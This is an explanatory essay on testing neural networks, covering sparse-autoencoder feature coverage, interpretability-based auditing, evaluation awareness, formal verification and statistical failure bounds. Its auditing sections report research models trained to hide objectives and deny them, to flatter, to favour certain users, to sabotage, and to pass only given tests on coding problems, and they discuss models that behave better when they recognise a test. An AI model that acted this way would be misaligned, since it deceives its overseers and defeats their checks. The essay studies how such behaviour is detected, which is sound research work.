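Retraining an SAE from a different random start produces a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that only about 30% of features were shared between two SAEs for Llama-3-8B trained on the same data. In five other models, Delisle and Tan found that 47% to 63% of features were shared. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

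Delisle and Tan found that the most important features in GPT-2 were less likely to recur in another run than features chosen at random. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicted text after they ablated it. About 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones.

The enormous activations again explain much of this. Suppose an SAE has to reproduce the activations (10, 0), where the first number is one of the enormous ones. It could use a single feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10. Or it could use two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 6.25. Both options reproduce the activations exactly, and TopK doesn't favour the first. Another run might learn a different pair.

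The pair also looks important for the wrong reason. Removing one of its features leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), so the second number, which should be zero, is wrong as well. Delisle and Tan found that this kind of sideways error caused most of the damage when they ablated such features in four models.

A tester who combined SAEs with importance-driven coverage, counting only the most important features, could therefore end up counting mostly features that exist in a single dictionary. The problem isn't universal, since 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred in two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction was weaker.

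Delisle and Tan raised the sharing rate by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the approximation afterwards. In the affected models, the rate for the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalising large feature activations also worked in GPT-2. In the example above, the pair has a total activation of 12.5 and the single feature has 10, so a penalty favours the single feature.

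Whole dictionaries still differ despite both results. Even after the correction, different runs shared only 44% to 68% of their features. If two testers ran the same suite with different dictionaries, a large part of one tester's list of missing features could have no counterpart in the other's.

Coverage also depends on dictionary size, because a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. Suppose a small dictionary has a single feature for birds and a larger one has separate features for ducks, owls, herons and ostriches. A test about ducks covers the only bird feature in the small dictionary but just one of the four in the larger one. Neither size is clearly right, and a larger dictionary can be less reliable. For one type of activation in Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that replacing the activations with SAE approximations preserved the model's performance less consistently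 with 65,000 features than with 16,000.

### Features that miss their own concept

If a feature stands for watermelons, it should activate on new sentences about watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked the model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

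Most features had high sensitivity. The average in Gemma 2 2B was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of a million. But of 1,347 features that scored very well for interpretability in one large dictionary, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less.

People who compared the new passages with the originals confirmed that the failures were usually due to the features. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

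Low sensitivity creates false gaps in coverage, because a feature can stay inactive even when the suite tests its concept. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.2, ten independent tests of its concept still have about an 11% chance of all failing to activate it. For a feature with a sensitivity of 0.86, three tests reduce that chance to about 0.3%. A varied suite can therefore overcome the problem for most of the features that Tian and colleagues measured. However, they had to leave out features that needed more context than a short passage provides, and features that were too rare, which are the ones a tester would most want to know about. These exclusions removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones.

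Some failures have a systematic cause called absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because an algebra feature activates. A coverage report could then list mathematics as untested even though the suite contains a lot of algebra. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, warns that an inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

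### Can testers trust the labels?

A list of missing features is useful only if the tester knows what the features mean. Researchers usually find out by looking at the text that activates a feature most strongly, but they can then confuse a concept with the words that tend to accompany it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues, who are not the *DeepGauge* group, studied features that appeared to represent reasoning. They selected the features whose activation differed most between text with step-by-step reasoning and text without it, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became active.

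For the remaining candidates, a language model looked for counterexamples by writing non-reasoning text that activated the features and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. None of the features met the researchers' strict definition of a reasoning feature. A tester who saw such a feature activate might think the suite had tested reasoning when it had only included words such as "wait" or "therefore".

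Ma and colleagues suggest the sparsity penalty as a possible explanation. In a simplified SAE with directions at right angles, minimising the training formula with λ = 1 reduces each feature's activation by 0.5, or to zero if it was below 0.5. If the word "wait" always adds 1 along one direction, the SAE keeps it with an activation of 0.5. But the SAE discards reasoning that is just as strong overall if it is spread across 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs are more complicated than their model.

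Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label, so language models label them. To check a label, another language model reads it and judges whether marked words in new passages fit. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this check can be too easy. In the stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature had their strongest activation exactly in the middle.

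Answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without using the labels, gave an average accuracy of 97.9% across passages that activated the feature and passages that didn't. The language models that read the labels reached 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, but counting the marks alone gave 96.9% and didn't rely on the least certain part of the reconstruction.

This shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a good label, but it doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. The few passages that could reveal whether they used it gave no sign that they did. When Chen removed the position clue, one model's predictions of feature activations correlated at 0.331 with the real ones when it read the correct labels, and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels do contain information, but a correlation of 0.331 is low enough that someone relying on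 them could easily misunderstand what a test has covered.

Even an accurate label usually describes when a feature activates rather than what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used model weights to find features that promote a coherent group of output words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". About 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met this criterion.

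These percentages depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng used three criteria and set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer. In that layer, 12.5% of features would pass all three if the criteria were unrelated, and 50% would pass if they always agreed. The other three-quarters of features therefore aren't necessarily meaningless. Some may direct attention between words, a role that would not appear as a group of output words.

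### The case for features

In defence of SAEs, many of these features do affect the model. Liu and Deng ablated features linked to a group of words, and in 88% to 100% of cases the linked word's score changed more than when they ablated comparable features. He et al. used SAE features to make Qwen3 models refuse requests. Delisle and Tan's corrections also suggest that some of the instability comes from the training method and that better training can reduce it.

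Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026; not the designers of importance-driven coverage), who found that the space spanned by a set of features largely recurs in another run even when the individual features don't. A coverage measure based on groups of related features might therefore give more consistent results than one that counts each feature separately.

How useful an SAE is depends on what the tester already knows. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in controlling which language a model writes in, where directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. Still, if a tester can name a concept and give examples of it, a direct method such as a trained classifier or RACC is simpler and may well work better.

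The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody has named the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can help researchers explore data without deciding in advance what to look for. Suggesting new tests is a similar task, and an SAE can help with it as long as some of the suggestions are useful, even if its dictionary is neither complete nor unique.

A tester could therefore use feature coverage to look for missing tests without setting a target percentage. If a feature stays inactive, the tester can collect text that activates it, check that it also activates on new examples, and see whether another dictionary contains a similar feature. The tester can then write ordinary tests for the concept and judge the model by its answers. The fair test described for image networks would show whether this method finds more distinct faults than choosing tests at random.

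## Can interpretability tell testers what to test?

Interpretability can suggest useful tests and help explain failures that testers have already seen, but it is less reliable for discovering hidden behaviour. In a comparison on 56 language models, the best tools used only inputs and outputs. If a search of a model's internals finds no hidden behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

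The procedure treats activations as a source of ideas for tests, rather than as something to cover. A tester

1. finds a feature, or a circuit (a set of components that together do a task),
2. forms a hypothesis about how it affects the network's behaviour,
3. writes inputs that would confirm or refute the hypothesis,
4. runs them, and
5. changes the feature or circuit directly to see whether the behaviour changes.

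The outputs still decide whether a test passes, so if the hypothesis is wrong, the tester wastes some tests but doesn't pass the network based on a misread feature.

### From a circuit to a test

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) went through all five steps to find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, sometimes makes up facts. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces the model's feed-forward neurons with 30 million learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a single prompt, it then estimates how strongly the active features influence each other and the output, and shows the result in a diagram called an attribution graph.

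The model had no information about anyone named Michael Batkin and, when asked which sport he plays, replied that it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph, this reply came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names switched this group on. Features that are active on any question to the chatbot did too, so declining to answer seemed to be the default.

Something must override the default when the model does answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that features representing familiar people and topics do this, so they asked the same question about Michael Jordan. The model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, and the graph showed "known answer" features suppressing them.

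The two prompts could differ in other ways, so the researchers also changed the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "known answer" features turned up | the model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "known answer" features turned down | the model sometimes answers with a word like "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "unknown name" features turned up | the model still doesn't refuse |

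The last result did not fit the hypothesis. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activations, which increases the risk that the intervention itself creates the effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Even so, the circuit suggests where the model is likely to fail. If a familiar name is enough to activate the "known answer" features, the model may make something up when the person is famous but the fact is obscure. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention, and none of those features were active.

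A tester could build a test suite from this finding by asking for obscure facts about famous people. However, the researchers already knew that language models invent citations, so they used the circuit to explain a known failure, not to find a new one. The study also covers only a few prompts, so it doesn't show whether such questions would find more errors than ordinary questions.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later went further and found why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

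In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model answered in it, and even before the word "vodka", a possible cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers, and they found examples when they searched it.

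This resembles debugging ordinary code, where an engineer starts with a wrong output and finds the line that caused it. The wrong outputs had already revealed the problem, and interpretability only helped diagnose it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers use auditing games to test whether interpretability can reveal problems that testers don't know about. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it.

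The best-known game comes from Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

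In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped the three succeed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes with this model depended heavily on access to its training data, so the result doesn't show what activations can reveal by themselves.

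Human auditors can't repeat the same auditing game because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing them with a language model agent that questions the target model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both crucial.

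However, those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the first SAE may have been little more than an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating text. A tester who doesn't know what the flaw is can't make sure the SAE's training data covers it.

They repeated the audit with an SAE and an NLA, both trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The SAE didn't reliably help in any setting. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the NLA to the answer. The NLA's descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

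This is the clearest evidence that activations can reveal something that questioning alone tends to miss, but it has several weaknesses:

- The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned from the invented documents.
- The NLA worked when it read a layer just before the middle of the model. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models.
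- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports that they had marked by hand.
- Agents with the NLA did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits. They were better at explaining the ones they found.

### Black-box tools in a larger comparison

A test with only one planted flaw may favour a particular tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

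An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and sometimes had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the agent's average success rate without an extra tool and with each of several tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many openings of documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
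| Many openings of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many questions with the first words of the answer fixed | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. In each, a second language model writes a large and varied set of prompts, and the agent reads what the target produces. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them too rarely or used them badly.

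White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Steering towards honesty was harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

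For one behaviour, an SAE made a large difference. Some models argued against AI regulation, but only when someone asked about specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. With SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, it asked more questions about policy and succeeded in 8. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

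Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with it. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

An agent can also fail to make good use of the right evidence from a tool. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE's output included features for programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and never tried an impossible problem. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents improve.

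Their results may not apply to flaws that arise naturally. Brief training on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make these models easier to audit than real ones. The comparison also predates NLAs, but it included activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, which were among the best white-box tools. On the easiest models, the oracles beat ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

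### Does a model recognise a test?

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both situations. Test scenarios often contain cues that they are artificial, and a model that recognises a test from these cues may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They can search the model's answers for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

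Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this with an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 standard evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's answers never mentioned a test.

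Nobody can check directly whether the descriptions are right, so the researchers made 11 sets of prompts more realistic and measured the rate again. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same for every set, although some differences were too small to be reliable.

Testers can use these results without knowing exactly how the model represents a test. If one evaluation is flagged much more often than another, testers should rewrite it first. The rates are useful only for comparison, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model recognises the test one time in five.

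Anthropic has included internal checks of this kind in system cards, its reports on new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments that suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then repeat scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. In a card published in February 2026, Anthropic repeated such experiments and added an estimate of how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has also tried using activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its assessments.

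Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out in April. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, the internal check found signs that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The notes also give results for individual turns in these conversations:

| What the check found | Share of turns |
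|---|---|
| No sign that the model recognised a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| A remark in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Internal signs were much more common than remarks, so a search of the outputs alone would have missed most of them. But the internal check also missed cases. The model remarked on being tested in about 1.1% of turns, and the check found clear internal signs in only about a quarter of those. (Some of the others may have counted as unclear.)

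Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem with a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. The NLA flagged fewer responses than a simple search for remarks did, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. Even for tokens next to a remark, the descriptions often didn't mention a test.

### How much can the tools explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they don't explain why the model moves information from one word to another. They also put whatever the learned features fail to reproduce into "error nodes", which have no interpretation.

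A low success rate for an interpretability method matters less when choosing tests than when proving that a system is safe. If one prompt in four gives a good idea for a test, a tester can ignore the other three. But the prompts that researchers can explain may be simpler than the ones on which the model fails, and the tests would then focus on the wrong cases.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreak prompts of kinds that weren't in the training data. They compared SAE features with a linear probe trained directly on the activations. They measured performance by AUROC, which is 1 if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance.

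The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could even separate the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on unfamiliar requests. The SAE had apparently lost relevant information. Training the probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations lowered its AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. More training on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar requests only to 0.039.

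The SAE did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because all the questions in the data happened to be harmless. A probe could have learned the same shortcut and scored well without recognising harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. It also found that adding SAEs to these methods did not consistently produce better classifiers.

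Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, and later evidence hasn't reversed that judgement. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they had chosen, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier for SAEs than a real model's activations, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with.

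The main improvement since then has been tools that describe activations in words, such as NLAs. These tools don't depend on a fixed dictionary, but NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input text. For example, a description may name a source that isn't mentioned there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

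NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Testers then have to choose which activations to describe, and they may miss important ones.

### What does finding nothing show?

A tester who finds a feature that seems to encourage blackmail has good reason to write tests for blackmail. But the model may still blackmail someone even if the tester finds no such feature. The tool may be unable to represent the feature, as with the SAE trained without the invented documents, or it may read the wrong layer, as one of the NLAs did. The agent may also overlook the evidence, as happened with the programming problems.

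A behaviour may also be inactive on every prompt the tester examines. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* used activations from 50 general prompts. If a model treats Anthropic employees differently, the relevant features may not activate on any of those prompts.

How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a tester depends on how often the method finds such behaviours when they are present. Suppose that a model has a particular hidden behaviour with probability p, and that the method would detect it with probability d. If the method never raises a false alarm, then after a search that finds nothing,

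probability that the behaviour is present = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the prior probability is 10% and the detection rate is 58%, the average for the best tool in *AuditBench*, the probability falls to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, the average across tools on the hardest group of models, it falls to about 8.0%. To bring it below 1%, the method would need a detection rate above 90%. These figures are only illustrations, since the agents in *AuditBench* had ten guesses and could not report that nothing was wrong.

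Detection rates from planted behaviours also may not carry over to other behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, a method that catches such models only half the time would catch all three in one trial in eight. The researchers also had not trained the models to conceal the sabotage, so the result applies only to models that sabotage openly.

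A complete explanation of a network would avoid the problem, because a tester could check that none of the network's circuits produce the behaviour. But searching for one quickly becomes impractical. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Checking those pairs at a million a second would take about 14 years, and a circuit can involve far more than two features.

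Several versions of the smallest-circuit problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Researchers use shortcuts, such as following only the strongest connections, but these can miss circuits with backups. Theorists have also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain networks that no feasible inspection would detect.

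### Assurance or one source of evidence?

Some researchers hope that interpretability will help to show that a system is safe. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, want to understand models well enough to judge whether they are fit for purpose. Interpretability can add to ordinary tests because an internal check can reveal that a model recognised a test it passed, which the answer alone may not show. The tools are also improving. NLAs succeeded on the model with the hidden objective without the training data that earlier audits had needed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in future audits before release.

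Other researchers see interpretability as one source of evidence among several. Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs will transform the field, and they aren't sure that a model has a single true set of concepts to discover. But they think an approximate account may be enough to investigate a mysterious failure or even detect deception, provided it does better than simpler methods on a practical task. The results of *AuditBench* support this view, because the best white-box tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others.

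Despite the two groups' differences, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator to give Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong answer, 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum in advance. An attribution graph supported this explanation by showing that the earlier result outweighed the calculator's.

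One tool can also detect information that another misses. An NLA may miss information that the model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour, but a probe might still detect it. A linear probe or an SAE may miss information that isn't stored along a single direction. Agreement between tools is stronger evidence than a result from one tool alone, as long as they don't share a weakness.

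The main disagreement is over how much reassurance to take from an internal check that finds little. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic considered the 29% rate for Claude Mythos Preview low enough, together with other evidence, to believe it understood the model's behaviour in unusual cases reasonably well. That rate counts only what the check detected. The check found clear signs in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test, so the true rate could be considerably higher. It could also be lower if some detections were false alarms, and we can't tell from the published rates alone which error is larger.

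## What can be verified without explaining the activations?

Testers can prove that a network gives the required answer on every input in a precisely described set, and they can bound how often it fails on inputs like those it will receive in use. They can do both without knowing what any neuron represents, but they need a requirement about inputs and outputs, which is much easier to write for an aircraft controller than for a chatbot.

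### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a network meets a requirement on all inputs in a set. The most common requirement is local robustness. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a network f, an input x and a maximum change δ:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

For images, the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel. A proof rules out every adversarial example within distance δ of x. It doesn't show that the network's answer at x is correct, and it doesn't apply to images farther than δ from x.

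A small invented network shows how a verifier finds such a proof. The network reads one number, the brightness x, and accepts the input if its score s is positive:

n₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)

s = 0.3 − n₁ − n₂

At x = 0.5 the score is 0.3, so the network accepts. The requirement is that it still accepts if the brightness changes by up to 0.2. Then x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and each neuron's activation lies between 0 and 0.2. Taking the worst value for each neuron separately gives s ≥ 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which doesn't settle the question. The verifier therefore splits neuron 1 into its two cases:

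| Case | Range of x | n₁ | n₂ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 on | 0.5 to 0.7 | at most 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 1 off | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 | at most 0.2 | 0.1 |

The score is positive in both cases, so the network accepts every brightness in the range. If the requirement allowed changes of up to 0.4, the verifier would find a counterexample at x = 0.9, where the score is −0.1.

Splitting all n neurons of a large network could take 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers split as few as they can. Bounds on a neuron's sum often show that the sum can't change sign within the input set, so that neuron doesn't need splitting. If x were limited to values between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, neuron 1 would always be on and neuron 2 always off.

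For the remaining neurons, the leading tools enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If a neuron's sum z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above 0.5z + 0.1. The two neurons in the example have sums z and −z, so the z terms cancel when their upper bounds are added, and their activations add up to at most 0.2. This proves the property without splitting. Verifiers split a neuron only where such bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound.

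Verification doesn't require the activations to mean anything, so polysemantic neurons are no obstacle. "On" and "off" are two cases that together cover every possibility, much as a proof about whole numbers may treat odd and even numbers separately. Rewriting a network without changing what it computes can change its neuron coverage (NC), but not whether the property holds. It can, however, change how hard the proof is. A tool called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them so that neurons with a fixed sign no longer have one.

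### How large can the networks be?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results of the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

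Researchers chose the problems to suit the contest, so the 94% success rate may not hold for networks in general. A deliberately simple entry that never splits neurons settled 1,551 problems.

The networks ranged from 275 to 138 million parameters:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | stability over part of the range of possible states |
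| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | ten properties of the turn advice |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | answers don't change if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | answers don't change when one pixel, several or all of them change |

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. If a property lets only one pixel vary, many neurons may keep the same sign throughout, which makes verification easier. Transformers are hard to verify at any size, so the transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

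Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of them. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

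A verification result also depends on the verifier having no bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an unfinished tool. Some problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof, and the organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so an input very close to the limit can get a different answer in practice.

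### Why is there no such property for safe text?

The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the aircraft's state and choose a turn. Engineers can write a requirement as inequalities, for example that the network must not give certain advice when its inputs lie in certain ranges. To do the same for "helpful" or "safe" text, someone would have to describe the relevant requests exactly and give a rule that sorts every possible answer into acceptable and unacceptable. Nobody knows how to write that rule, because whether an answer is safe can depend on facts that aren't in the text. The safety of an answer about medication, for example, can depend on who asked and on medical facts the text doesn't include.

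The contest's one language problem, safeNLP, shows that current tools are far from handling free text. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated variations of each sentence, with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the network gives every point in the box the same, correct class.

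Such a classifier could screen messages for a chatbot, but the proof covers points in a box rather than sentences. The box may exclude a phrasing that the designers didn't generate and include a sentence with a different meaning.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a substitute for the missing rule. To define "the model writes buggy code", they would ask GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and count the code as buggy if it answers "yes". This definition is precise enough for mathematics. However, a proof would then be about GPT-4's answer, and the verifier would have to analyse both models.

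### Bounding the failure rate

Statistical testing needs only a way to judge each output, which can be a person. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In other words, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a run of 3,000 tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

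The bound holds for any network, whatever its size, but only if the tester draws the inputs independently and in the proportions that occur in use. Ten photographs of the same junction, for example, provide little more evidence than one. The tester must also judge the outputs correctly and test the version that people will use.

Verifying very low failure rates this way is impractical. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a target for road vehicles of at most one failure in 100 million driving hours. Supporting a claim that a vehicle meets this target would take 300 million driving hours without a failure, or about 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night.

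Goldman and Tsotsos also argue that no image dataset can ever be large enough. They cite a conservative estimate that a camera could take 10⁴⁰⁰ different photographs at 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so any test set contains only a tiny fraction of them. This doesn't undermine the 3/n bound, which doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Their stronger argument is that nobody draws test images at random. Dataset builders choose categories, then fill each one with whatever images they can find, often from search engines. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable estimates only under assumptions that are very hard to check, such as that the selection within each category is close to random.

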